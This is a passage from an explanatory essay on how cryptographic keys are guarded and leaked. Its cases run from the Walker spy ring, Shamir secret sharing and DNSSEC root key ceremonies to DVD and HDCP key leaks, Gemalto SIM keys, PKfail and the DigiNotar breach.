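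Sending keys by radio leaves the first key to be delivered some other way. If that key arrives on punched tape, a clerk can copy the tape. The clerk's buyer can then decipher the next key from a recording of the radio transmission, and repeat this for as long as each new key depends on the last. People who work where the keys are generated may also be able to copy them. Electronic keys don't protect messages after the machine has deciphered them. Whitworth photographed classified messages as well as keys on his last ship, although the Soviets complained that the first set of photographs was out of focus.

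Background reinvestigation could have ended Walker's 17 years of spying sooner, though it wouldn't have blocked any single act of copying. Heath found the Navy's personnel investigations cursory, often late and based largely on hunches. A check on Whitworth's finances in 1980 might have turned up the $100,000 Walker gave him that June, or the false tax returns for which he was later convicted. After the arrests, NSA's communications security chief, Walter Deeley, reinstated a special clearance, with a polygraph test, for people who handled keys, although he doubted he had the authority to do so alone.

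Vetting and key accounting cannot stop a former employee from disclosing secrets he remembers. Ronald Pelton, an NSA analyst with a nearly photographic memory, filed for bankruptcy in April 1979 and resigned that July. In 1980 he contacted the Soviets and told them about his old work from memory.

An investigator could have learned more from Walker's family than from his paperwork. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), his Soviet handlers had warned him that his ex-wife Barbara was a weak link. She told the FBI about him in November 1984, but she was an admitted alcoholic, and at first the FBI did nothing. Agents in Norfolk eventually sent for his Navy personnel file, couldn't understand the jargon and asked NSA to explain it. NSA told them that if Walker was a spy, the United States had a big problem.

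## Splitting and layering keys so that no single holder suffices

Two-person control would have put a witness beside John Walker, but the cards they handled would still have carried complete keys. Another approach is to split each key so that nobody has a complete one to copy. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it.

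Shamir started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. If they use padlocks, they need 462, one for each possible group of five, which that group can't open. Each scientist then has to carry 252 keys, one for every group of five among the other ten, whereas with Shamir's method each carries one number.

### Two shares out of three

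Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A dealer, who may be a person or a program, makes the secret the height of a line at x = 0, picks the slope at random, and hands out other points on the line as shares.

Suppose that the secret is 7 and the random slope is 5. The dealer works modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder:

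f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

The share for x = 1 is 12. For x = 2 the sum is 17, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, and for x = 3 it is 22, which leaves 5. Each of the three holders gets one share and knows its x. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, adding 17 whenever a result is negative.

| Shares used | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 0 − 12 = −12, or 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
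| 12 and 5 | (5 − 12) ÷ 2 = 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| 0 and 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − (2 × 5) = −10, or 7 |

The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 12, 1 with a slope of 11, and so on up to 16 with a slope of 13. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 are equally likely. More computing power doesn't help her, for the same reason it doesn't help against a one-time pad. For a real key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

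The remainders are necessary because, with ordinary arithmetic and no negative numbers, the holder of a share of 12 would know that the secret was at most 12. The slope also has to be truly random. Schneier (1992), in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, warns that the scheme is only as good as its random number generator. If a faulty generator picked only slopes from 4 to 7, the first holder could narrow the secret down to 5, 6, 7 or 8.

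To require three shares instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with two random coefficients, and each additional required share adds one more coefficient. An organisation can also give some people extra shares. In one of Shamir's examples, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. Ordinary executives have one each, vice-presidents have two, and the president has three, so the president can sign alone.

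Shamir also proposed changing the shares from time to time without changing the secret, by drawing a new line from the same starting height. With a slope of 9, the shares become 16, 8 and 0. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 12, and later gets the second holder's new share, 8, will calculate 16 instead of the secret, 7. But any two old shares still give 7, so the holders have to destroy their old shares.

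Secret sharing protects a key better in storage than in use. In the cheque example, the executives put their cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and erases the key. The device holds the complete key while it signs, so anyone who has tampered with it beforehand can keep a copy. Shamir argued that the device needs no protection from inspection because it contains no secret, but that is true only between signatures.

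### A hierarchy of 1,011 keys

An organisation that opens thousands of files an hour can't bring three people together for each one. It can instead layer its keys, using lesser keys for daily work and the most valuable key only rarely.

In envelope encryption, which cloud companies offer their customers, a program generates a separate data key for each file and encrypts the file with it. The program then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a key-encryption key. The wrapped data key can be stored on the same disk as the file because it is useless without the key-encryption key. A root key wraps the key-encryption keys and stays inside a hardware security module (HSM).

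Reading a file reverses the order. The HSM unwraps a key-encryption key for a key server, which keeps it in memory. The key server unwraps the data key and passes it to the program, which decrypts the file and erases the data key. No person has to see a readable key, which Barker and Barker prefer in their NIST guideline.

Suppose a company has 1,000 files, each with its own data key. Ten key-encryption keys wrap 100 data keys each, and one root key wraps those ten.

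| Stolen key | Files the thief can read | Work to replace the key |
|---|---|---|
| One data key | 1 | Re-encrypt the file and wrap its new key |
| One key-encryption key | 100 | Rewrap 100 data keys and wrap the new key-encryption key |
| The root key | 1,000 | Rewrap 10 key-encryption keys |

The middle column assumes that the thief also has the encrypted files and the wrapped keys. A key-encryption key on its own opens nothing.

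Replacing an upper key takes little work because only the data keys under it have to be re-encrypted, not the files. A hundred 32-byte data keys total 3,200 bytes, plus a little for the wrapping. If each file were a terabyte, re-encrypting a hundred of them would mean moving 100 terabytes, which takes about 22 hours in each direction over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

Rewrapping encrypts the same data key again under a different key. This takes little computation because the data key doesn't change, but for the same reason it often fails to repair a theft. If a thief has already copied the data key, it still opens the file. If he has copied a key-encryption key along with the 100 data keys it wraps, he can unwrap all of them, and changing the upper layers won't stop him. The owner then has to re-encrypt all 100 files under new data keys, which protects whatever people add to the files later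 but not the copies the thief took.

Rewrapping helps if the thief has the key-encryption key but hasn't yet reached the wrapped data keys. The owner can rewrap the data keys under a new key-encryption key and destroy every copy wrapped under the old one, including those in backups. The thief could still unwrap any data keys found on a forgotten backup tape.

### Using the root key without stealing it

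A hardware security module releases a key only in wrapped form, if at all, so someone who steals a record of its past outputs still doesn't have the root key.

An intruder may not need the root key. If he takes over a key server that has permission to use the HSM, he can send the HSM one wrapped key-encryption key after another and get each back in readable form. The HSM processes these as ordinary requests from an authorised machine. The owner is still better off than if the root key had leaked, because the intruder has to keep making requests, which are logged, and the owner can cut him off, though he keeps any keys he has already unwrapped.

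The rules about who may request a key matter as much as the device that holds it. Some systems release a key only after the requesting machine's chip supplies signed evidence of the software the machine is running. Others require several people to approve each request, which is practical only when requests are rare.

Layering also leaves a top key that no other key encrypts. As Shamir pointed out, encrypting a key under another key changes the problem without solving it. The usual answer is to lock up the top key and split the means of using or restoring it. The internet's domain name system has done this in public since 2010.

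### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, detect forged answers. Resolvers check these signatures along a chain. The root's signature confirms the key of .org, and .org's signature confirms the key of example.org. No higher signature confirms the root's key, so every resolver that checks signatures must already have the public half of that key in its settings.

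The root also has two layers of keys. Verisign, an American company, signs the root's daily records with a zone signing key. IANA, the part of the internet naming body ICANN that manages the root, uses a key signing key to sign Verisign's keys and for almost nothing else. This upper key certifies the lower ones rather than encrypting them.

Every quarter, Verisign sends IANA a file of keys to sign. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how the file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own set of keys, and how the signatures overlap by at least five days. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), no signature may be valid for longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. Even if someone stole one of Verisign's keys unnoticed, resolvers would stop accepting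 it within about six months.

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year to sign these files, at two secure sites it labels East and West. The policy and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) divide the work so that no participant has everything it requires.

| Role | What the person has | What the person can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer (seven) | The key to a deposit box containing a smartcard | Activate the HSM, which takes three officers' cards |
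| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that fits every deposit box | Open a box, which also needs the officer's key |
| Internal witness | No key to the boxes; accompanies the administrator into the ceremony and safe rooms | Open a box |
| Recovery share holder (seven) | One share of the key that protects the backups | Rebuild that key, which takes five shares |

The crypto officers and share holders come from separate organisations with no connection to ICANN, its subsidiary that runs the root key, or Verisign. This is much better than the Navy's position with Walker, who could choose friends and family as his accomplices.

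At a ceremony, the staff bring the HSM out of a locked safe in a locked room. The administrator and each officer open that officer's deposit box together, and the officers put their cards into the HSM one at a time. At least three officers must stay while the HSM is active. Anything a trusted person isn't watching goes into a signed, sealed bag with a serial number. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it. The protection comes from the boxes and the people in the room, and a private PIN would be one more thing for an officer to forget.

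The backups combine wrapping with secret sharing. IANA keeps copies of the signing key at each site, encrypted with a second key that an HSM generated. Seven outsiders hold shares of the second key. A burglar who emptied the safe would get a wrapped key that he couldn't open. Five dishonest share holders could together recover the second key, but they would have no backup to use it on. The share holders must prove each year that they still have their shares. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records that two holders were replaced in April 2024, when IANA also reissued the cards.

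Before IANA can use a new key, staff in trusted roles must carry it between the sites in a sealed bag. If anyone loses track of the bag on the way, the policy is to treat the key as compromised and never use it. IANA destroys old signing keys rather than archiving them, in line with the NIST guideline's rule for private signing keys.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if too few officers can attend, the current signatures are about to expire, and there is no time to reschedule or collect the officers' keys. Because the PIN is public, staff then have everything they need to activate the HSM. The requirement for three officers therefore depends on locks, witnesses and seals, which make misuse conspicuous but not impossible. Drilling does not bypass the requirement for five shares, which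 is enforced mathematically.

IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. A clean audit alone proves little, since Walker's paperwork was also in order. But Walker had sole custody of used keys for up to 72 hours, while the root key's administrator may not enter the room alone.

### The key change of October 2026

A company can replace the root key in its own hierarchy in an afternoon, but replacing the DNS root key takes years because resolvers all over the world rely on it and IANA can't update them. IANA had replaced the key only once before, in October 2018.

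IANA generated a successor to the 2018 key in April 2023 but abandoned it. ICANN explains that an upgrade to new HSMs made another new key necessary. IANA generated that key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024 and published its public half in the root in January 2025. Many resolvers adopt a new key automatically, but only after seeing it, signed by the current key, for 30 days, so a forger who controls the old key briefly can't get them to accept a false successor. ICANN reported before the change that over 95% of the resolvers that send it such data had adopted the new key. That figure excludes resolvers that don't report, which may well be the neglected ones.

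The switch took place on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. The German newsletter Domain Brief knew of no large failure, but its article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* described two complaints from user forums. An administrator wrote that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so e-mail was piling up. Another user had a router whose built-in software had only the old key.

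The old key no longer signs anything, but IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* still lists it as a valid trust anchor, so a thief who had it could forge signatures that many resolvers would accept. IANA plans to revoke the key on 11 January 2027, remove it from the root on 22 March and delete the private half at a ceremony in late April. The revocation will reach only resolvers that update their trust anchors automatically. If an administrator entered the old key by hand, it stays until an administrator removes it.

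IANA wants to change the key every three years and keep each successor on standby for about two years before it takes over. The previous two keys each signed for about eight years. More frequent changes should expose forgotten routers sooner, and a successor that resolvers already trust would let IANA switch early in an emergency.

### An election that nobody could count

Each additional person needed to recover a secret is another person who can lose a share, fall ill or refuse to cooperate. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs several of the main academic cryptography conferences, ran into this problem in its 2025 election.

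The IACR used Helios, a voting system that encrypts each ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to contribute before anyone could read the result. Each trustee computed a separate part of the decryption, so they didn't need to assemble the complete key on one machine. This made Helios safer in that respect than Shamir's cheque-signing device. But one trustee permanently lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes, although they were intact. *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the IACR's announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

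The IACR annulled an election because a trustee lost a decryption key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* names the trustee as Moti Yung. The IACR had required all three trustees to take part in decryption so that no two of them could secretly work out the result or read individual votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The IACR started a new election at once. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that Yung resigned and that the association decided to require two of three trustees in future.

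The original choice made some sense. A second election takes a few weeks and causes some embarrassment, but if two trustees read the ballots, they would permanently compromise the secrecy of how people voted. The IACR has now accepted a somewhat higher risk of collusion to make another lost election much less likely.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that there are *n* holders and any *k* of them can rebuild the secret. A thief needs *k* shares. The owner is locked out once fewer than *k* remain, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 losses. Added together, these come to

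k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

whatever the threshold. Raising it by one makes theft harder by one share and a lockout easier by one share. To improve both, the owner has to add holders.

If each share has an independent chance *p* of theft in a year, a two-of-three scheme fails to a thief when he gets exactly two shares or all three:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With *p* at 1%, this is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,400. A lockout also takes two losses, so if each share also has a 1% chance of being lost, the risk of a lockout is the same. The table gives the results for other schemes with the same invented rates.

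| Scheme | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of a lockout in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three holders, each with a full copy | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Three of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Three of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five of seven | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 29,000 |

Shamir recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1, as in two of three or three of five, where theft and lockout take the same number of shares. This makes sense if theft and lockout are about equally likely and equally bad, but often they aren't. People probably lose shares more often than they sell them. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of losing a share and a 0.1% chance of having it stolen. With a threshold of three, the yearly chance of lockout is about 1 in 860 and of theft about 1 in 100 million. With a threshold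 of two, the chance of lockout falls to about 1 in 33,000 and the chance of theft rises to about 1 in 100,000, which most owners would prefer.

The smallest of these numbers are not very reliable because they depend on holders losing or leaking their shares independently. One fire can destroy three shares kept in the same building, and one holder can persuade two colleagues to collude. Independence is a more realistic assumption for seven holders in separate organisations and countries than for seven people in one office.

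The harm from a lockout depends on what the key is for. Losing the only key to an encrypted archive means losing the archive, whereas the owner of a lost signing key can make another, but everyone who relied on the old one has to accept the replacement. For the DNS root, this is so disruptive that IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* prescribes the same emergency change whether the key is lost or stolen.

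This may be why IANA uses two thresholds. It needs officers about four times a year, on fixed dates, and an officer can miss a flight. If each officer had a 10% chance of missing a ceremony, requiring five of the seven would cause about one ceremony in 39 to fail, or roughly one a decade, while requiring three would cause about one in 5,700 to fail. The share holders have to assemble only if every HSM that holds the signing key has failed, so IANA can require five of them.

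Both figures again assume that absences are unrelated, but in 2020 the pandemic kept everyone at home at once. IANA signed three quarters' worth of Verisign's keys at a single ceremony that April, and did the same the following February, so that it could go longer without assembling anyone. The advance signatures then had to be kept safe too. Under the current policy, IANA gives Verisign only the signatures that expire within 180 days and holds the rest.

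## Keys handed to manufacturers and suppliers, 1999 to 2024

A film studio that sells encrypted discs has to let many people hold keys. Every player must decrypt the film by itself in a customer's home, so every company that makes players needs a key, and every customer gets one inside the player. IANA, by contrast, can choose who looks after the DNS root key, and none of those people can use it alone.

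### How one player key opened DVDs

The Content Scramble System (CSS) has encrypted commercial DVDs since about 1996. A set of keys encrypts the film, and a disc key encrypts that set. The disc carries about 400 copies of its disc key, each encrypted under a different player key. A player uses its player key to decrypt the matching copy, then uses the disc key to decrypt the set of keys that unlocks the film. According to ISE (2005), a security consultancy, every player of a given model had the same keys.

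Any single player key therefore opened every disc. If one leaked, the studios could omit the copy of the disc key that it unlocked from future discs, but then no player with that key could play new films, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

The industry body that licensed CSS gave keys to software companies as well as hardware makers, so some keys were on ordinary PCs, where anyone could take a program apart. It refused licences to developers for Linux, a free operating system, because they publish their source code. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that people who wanted to play DVDs on Linux had to work out the system themselves. In 1999 a programmer found the player key in software from Xing, a licensee that had not hidden it properly. That October Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. He said most of the code that broke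 the system came from anonymous contacts online.

The Xing key also exposed the other player keys. Anyone who had it could recover a disc's key, and the disc carried that same key encrypted under each of the other player keys. A codebreaker therefore had the cipher's input and output, and only had to find the player key that connected them. In *Working PlayerKey cracker*, a message of 28 October 1999, the programmer Frank Stevenson reported that he could find a player key from five bytes of known output, so there was no longer any point in revoking the Xing key alone.

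Eleven days later, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that the ciphers were so weak that nobody needed a player key. Better custody would therefore only have delayed the collapse. The keys were also only 40 bits long, and a computer that tried a million a second would get through the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys in 13 days.

### AACS and HDCP

The studios replaced CSS with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, which went on sale in 2006. AACS uses 128-bit keys and, as ISE notes, gives each player its own set so that the licensing body can revoke one player without revoking the others.

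The design was much better, but licensed software players still had to load keys into the memory of a customer's PC. In December 2006 an anonymous programmer released a tool that decrypted HD DVDs for anyone who supplied the keys, and others soon found keys in memory. Early in 2007 someone published a "processing key" that worked on the discs then on sale. The licensing body sent legal letters to websites that posted it, which prompted many more people to post it.

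The licensing body also revoked the software players' keys on new discs, and customers had to install updates to keep watching. Someone reportedly extracted the next processing key from an advance copy of a film about a week before discs using it went on sale. The revocation had worked as designed, but the updated programs still ran on customers' PCs.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the signal between a player and a screen. Each device has 40 secret numbers and a public label that picks out 20 of the 40 positions. When two devices connect, they exchange labels, and each adds up its own secret numbers at the positions in the other's label. Both get the same total, which they can use as a shared key, because the licensing body calculates every device's numbers from one master table of 40 rows and 40 columns.

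The secret keys from about 40 suitable devices are enough to recover the HDCP master table. Cryptographers published this weakness in 2001. In September 2010 the table appeared online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. It is unclear whether the person who posted it had collected device keys or had inside help.

The table is about 11 kilobytes. Anyone who has it can calculate valid secret numbers for any of roughly 138 billion labels, so revoking one label doesn't stop them. Intel's later versions of HDCP don't depend on the table, but older screens can't display video that requires them.

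### Cutting off one player in four

AACS revokes players using broadcast encryption, a method for sending one message to many devices while excluding chosen ones. Suppose there are four players, A, B, C and D. The licensing body makes seven keys and names each after the players that hold it: ABCD, AB, CD, A, B, C and D. Player B gets keys B, AB and ABCD.

| Players that should read the disc | Keys that encrypt the disc key |
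|---|---|
| All four | ABCD |
| All except B | A and CD |
| All except B and C | A and D |
| All except A and B | CD |

If B's keys leak, the studio puts two copies of the disc key on its next disc, one encrypted under A's own key and one under the key that C and D share. B has neither key. The other three players keep working, and nobody has to send them anything.

With a billion players, each needs 31 keys, and excluding one player takes 30 copies of the disc key. If players shared no keys, the studio would need a separate copy for every player, or about 17 gigabytes, more than three single-layer DVDs can hold. AACS uses a more elaborate version of the tree. It needs at most 1,999 copies to exclude a thousand scattered players, instead of about 20,000, but each player must store more keys.

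Revocation doesn't affect discs already sold. Those still have the copy encrypted under ABCD, so B's leaked keys still open them. A careful thief would publish ABCD instead of B, because all four players hold ABCD and publishing it wouldn't show whose keys leaked. The 2007 processing key was a shared key of this kind.

### Tracing the source, and how colluders confuse it

Traitor tracing is the attempt to identify the holder who leaked keys. If the licensing body obtains a pirate player that contains B's keys, it can try a test disc encrypted only under AB. The disc plays, so the keys came from A or B. A second disc, encrypted only under B, also plays, so they came from B. With a billion players, this takes about 30 tests.

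A pirate player with keys from both B and C is harder to test. It can try both sets of keys on a disc and play it only if they give the same disc key, which they do on a normal disc but may not on a test disc.

The thief may also leak the decrypted film and keep the keys secret. AACS lets a studio put several versions of some scenes on a disc, with differences too small for viewers to notice. Each player can decrypt only one version of each of these scenes.

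| Player | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | version 0 | version 0 |
| B | version 0 | version 1 |
| C | version 1 | version 0 |
| D | version 1 | version 1 |

A leaked film with version 0 of the first scene and version 1 of the second points to B. But the owners of A and D could have made it by joining A's first scene to D's second, which would frame B's owner.

The studio can prevent this by marking four scenes and giving each player version 1 of a different scene. A now has 1000, B has 0100, C has 0010 and D has 0001. A and D can't frame B because neither has version 1 of the second scene. They can still take the first scene from D and the fourth from A, which gives 0000. Any two players could have produced that, so it doesn't frame anyone innocent, but the studio can't tell who did it.

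Better codes use randomly chosen marks, with a small chance of identifying the wrong holder or nobody. The number of marks needed grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protection against ten takes about 25 times as many marks as protection against two. AI developers that give partners fingerprinted copies of a model face the same difficulty. Even a correct trace identifies only a player or a copy, and its owner may have been robbed.

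### SIM keys in the post

A mobile phone's SIM card contains a secret 128-bit key called Ki (The Register, 2015). The phone network has the same key and uses it to recognise the phone and encrypt its traffic. Operators generally don't make the cards themselves. Gemalto, based in the Netherlands, made about 2 billion a year for some 450 operators (The Intercept, 2015).

Gemalto wrote a key onto each chip and had to give the operator a file with the keys for the whole batch. In 2011 a single shipment from its Mexican plant to Deutsche Telekom contained 450,000 cards. Because the file held all the keys together, a thief who could read it would not have had to attack the cards one by one. Card makers could send such files by courier but more commonly used e-mail or FTP, an old way to transfer files over the internet.

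The Intercept based its report on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA. *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, a 2010 paper from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, describes collecting keys in transit between operators and the centres that program the cards. According to the paper, many card makers protected the key files with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally did not encrypt them at all. GCHQ searched the private e-mail of people who worked for operators and suppliers, and scored more than 150 addresses by how often their users mentioned certain technical terms.

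In one two-week trial, GCHQ read the e-mail of 130 people and found nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to particular phones. In another, it got 85,000 keys from six e-mail addresses. GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, a set of slides, claims 300,000 keys for a Somali operator. The Intercept puts the total for three months in the millions, although the individual cases it describes add up to fewer than 400,000.

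Gemalto (2015) responded six days after the report. It accepted that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation, because it had detected two sophisticated intrusions in the summer of 2010, but it disputed much of the rest of the report.

| Leaked documents | Gemalto's reply |
|---|---|
| GCHQ "believe we have their entire network" | The intruders reached only office networks, which don't store SIM keys |
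| GCHQ took keys in transit | By 2010 Gemalto normally used a secure transfer system, with rare exceptions |
| GCHQ found 300,000 keys for a Somali operator | Gemalto never sold cards to that operator, or to three others of the twelve in the documents |
| Gemalto had card-programming centres in Japan and Italy | It had none in either country at the time |

Gemalto's corrections about its customers and factories are fairly convincing, because it knew where it sold cards. GCHQ's failure to collect keys from Pakistani networks also supports Gemalto's account, since Gemalto says it used the secure system with operators there. Gemalto also cites a GCHQ table in which only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys, or 2%, came from SIM suppliers. If that is right, most of the leaks came from other companies' e-mail. This helps Gemalto's reputation, but a phone's owner is equally exposed whichever company leaked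 the key.

The assurance that nobody got beyond the office networks is weaker. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the Dutch security company Fox-IT says that a true forensic investigation of such a complex network was impossible in the time available. Gemalto relied partly on records of attacks it had noticed, which can't rule out one it missed. GCHQ's slide doesn't prove that anyone got further, since it records only what its author believed.

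They also disagreed about newer phones. Gemalto argued that stolen keys would expose only second-generation (2G) calls, because 3G and 4G have extra encryption and some operators use their own algorithms. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that no encryption survives the theft of its keys. Gemalto could be right if an operator's additional secrets had stayed safe, but Kerckhoffs told armies not to rely on secret algorithms. GCHQ's slides also list several other types of key that it collected along with Ki, so an intercepted file could contain more than one of a card's secrets.

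An operator can't normally change the Ki in a customer's card, so it has to replace the card. Gemalto pointed out that most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. This short life limits how long a thief can listen to new calls, but a stolen Ki can also decrypt old recordings, as Walker's expired key cards did. Phone networks at the time had no forward secrecy, in which devices agree on temporary keys and then destroy them so that someone who later steals the permanent key can't decrypt earlier conversations.

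### A test key that makers forgot to replace

Computer makers get secrets from their suppliers too, including some they are meant to throw away. In 2024, the security company Binarly named one such case PKfail. It involved Secure Boot, a feature of the firmware (the built-in software that starts a computer) that is supposed to run only approved programs before the operating system loads.

Secure Boot relies on a hierarchy of keys. The platform key at the top authorises changes to the key exchange keys, which authorise changes to two lists, one of permitted programs and certificates and one of forbidden ones. An attacker who has the private half of the platform key and administrator access to the computer can add his own key exchange key, use it to put a malicious program on the permitted list, and restart the computer. The program then runs before Windows or Linux does, with Secure Boot still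 on.

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies firmware code to many computer makers. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) concludes that AMI generated test platform keys and probably put them in its sample code, assuming that somebody further down the supply chain would replace them. AMI labelled the certificates "DO NOT TRUST", but firmware developers and computer makers, including Acer, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, left test keys in some of their products.

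Binarly counted almost 850 affected device models and 22 untrusted keys, most of them AMI's. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained an untrusted key. The earliest of these images dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. The same key appeared in both gaming laptops and server motherboards.

The private half of one AMI key had also leaked. Someone, apparently an employee of a firmware contractor, published source code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with the key in an encrypted file. The file's password was four characters long. If each could be any of the 95 characters on an English keyboard, a computer making a million guesses a second could try all 81 million or so possibilities in about 81 seconds. The code stayed up for at least four months. Binarly found this key in 364 products. To attack a computer that uses one of the other keys, someone would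 first have to get that key's private half from the supplier or another holder.

Users had been asking about the "DO NOT TRUST" labels for years, and a public vulnerability notice described the problem in 2016. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020, then rose again. From 2019, a service that distributes firmware to Linux users automatically searched for the label, but it missed keys in compressed parts of the firmware.

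Binarly offered a free checking service, and within two months people had uploaded 10,095 firmware images. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of them, or 7.8%. (The paper's figure of 8.5% is the ratio of affected images to safe ones.) The affected images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as PCs. Owners chose what to upload, so the sample may not represent computers in general, but the share is close to the 8% that Binarly had found in recent firmware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports no affected devices among that year's new releases as of May 2025.

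### Checking partners and replacing their keys

AMI used a warning label to instruct its partners, which had no effect on a company that didn't read it. Gemalto could offer operators a secure transfer system, but it says some operators and suppliers had chosen not to use such methods. The DVD licensing body could require Xing to hide its key, but it learned of Xing's failure only after somebody else had the key.

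A key's owner can sometimes check how a supplier handled it by examining the finished product. The public half of a platform key is in the firmware of every computer that uses it, so AMI could have looked for its test keys in finished products, as Binarly eventually did. But an owner can't tell from a SIM card whether someone e-mailed the file containing its key without encryption.

Once a key is inside products that other people have bought, its owner can't replace it alone, even after discovering a leak. For PKfail, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends installing new firmware from the computer's maker or using a tool that replaces the platform key. Both require somebody to update each machine. Intel's Boot Guard keys are even harder to change because Boot Guard checks the firmware against a value fused permanently into the hardware. In 2023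 a ransomware gang stole four private Boot Guard keys from the computer maker MSI and published them, which affected 116 MSI devices. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani were still finding new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys.

Makers can limit the damage from a leaked key by using more keys. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. A maker with six has fewer keys to guard, but if one leaks, the maker has to update a much larger share of its computers.

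An expiry date doesn't necessarily help either. Browser makers can cut off a certificate authority with a software update, but a PC's firmware keeps trusting a certificate until someone removes it from the permitted list. In March 2026, Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Secure Boot 2023 updates are failing across some PCs* (2026) described start-up warnings and failures as Microsoft tried to replace its 2011 Secure Boot certificates. One of these certificates expired on 27 June 2026, but according to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure Boot* (2026), the expiry did not change which programs a computer would start.

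## Signing keys and access tokens on the internet, 2011 to 2026

Web browsers and online services can stop accepting a stolen key much faster than a PC's firmware can, but a single key on the internet may authenticate millions of websites or accounts.

A stolen password opens one account. At login, the service checks the password against its records, may also require a code from the user's phone, and logs the attempt. Its identity system then issues a token, a short signed statement such as "this is Alice, until 5 p.m." The mail server never receives the password. It checks only the token's signature and lets in whoever presents the token.

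A thief with the identity system's signing key can write his own tokens, for Alice or anyone else, with any expiry time. He doesn't need Alice's password or phone, and she can't lock him out by changing her password. The identity system has no record of the tokens because it didn't issue them.

Browsers likewise accept a website's certificate if a certificate authority they trust has signed it. In 2011, nearly any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website, so a thief could target whichever authority was easiest to break into.

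| Stolen secret | Whom the thief can pose as | How others stop him |
|---|---|---|
| A password | One user | The user changes it |
| A website's private key | One website | The authority revokes the certificate, and browsers check |
| A certificate authority's signing key | Any website | Browser makers stop trusting the authority |
| An identity system's signing key | Any user of the services that accept it | Every such service stops accepting the key |

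### DigiNotar's active keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the government. It kept its signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) in a secured room, and staff had to use a smartcard to activate each key. In July 2011 an intruder nevertheless used the keys to sign at least 531 false certificates, according to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the official investigation report.

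The intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June through web servers with outdated software. A file on one of them contained a database password, which was the account name followed by "12345!". DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but the firewall rules between them had many exceptions. By 1 July the intruder had reached the segment with the eight servers that ran DigiNotar's certificate authorities, and he eventually controlled all eight.

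The attacker could use DigiNotar's keys without extracting them, because the hardware security modules accepted requests from the servers he controlled as long as a key was active, and many of the keys were active all the time. Fox-IT worked this out from the servers' logs. On six of the eight servers, software was automatically producing and signing lists of revoked certificates, a routine safety measure that required an active key.

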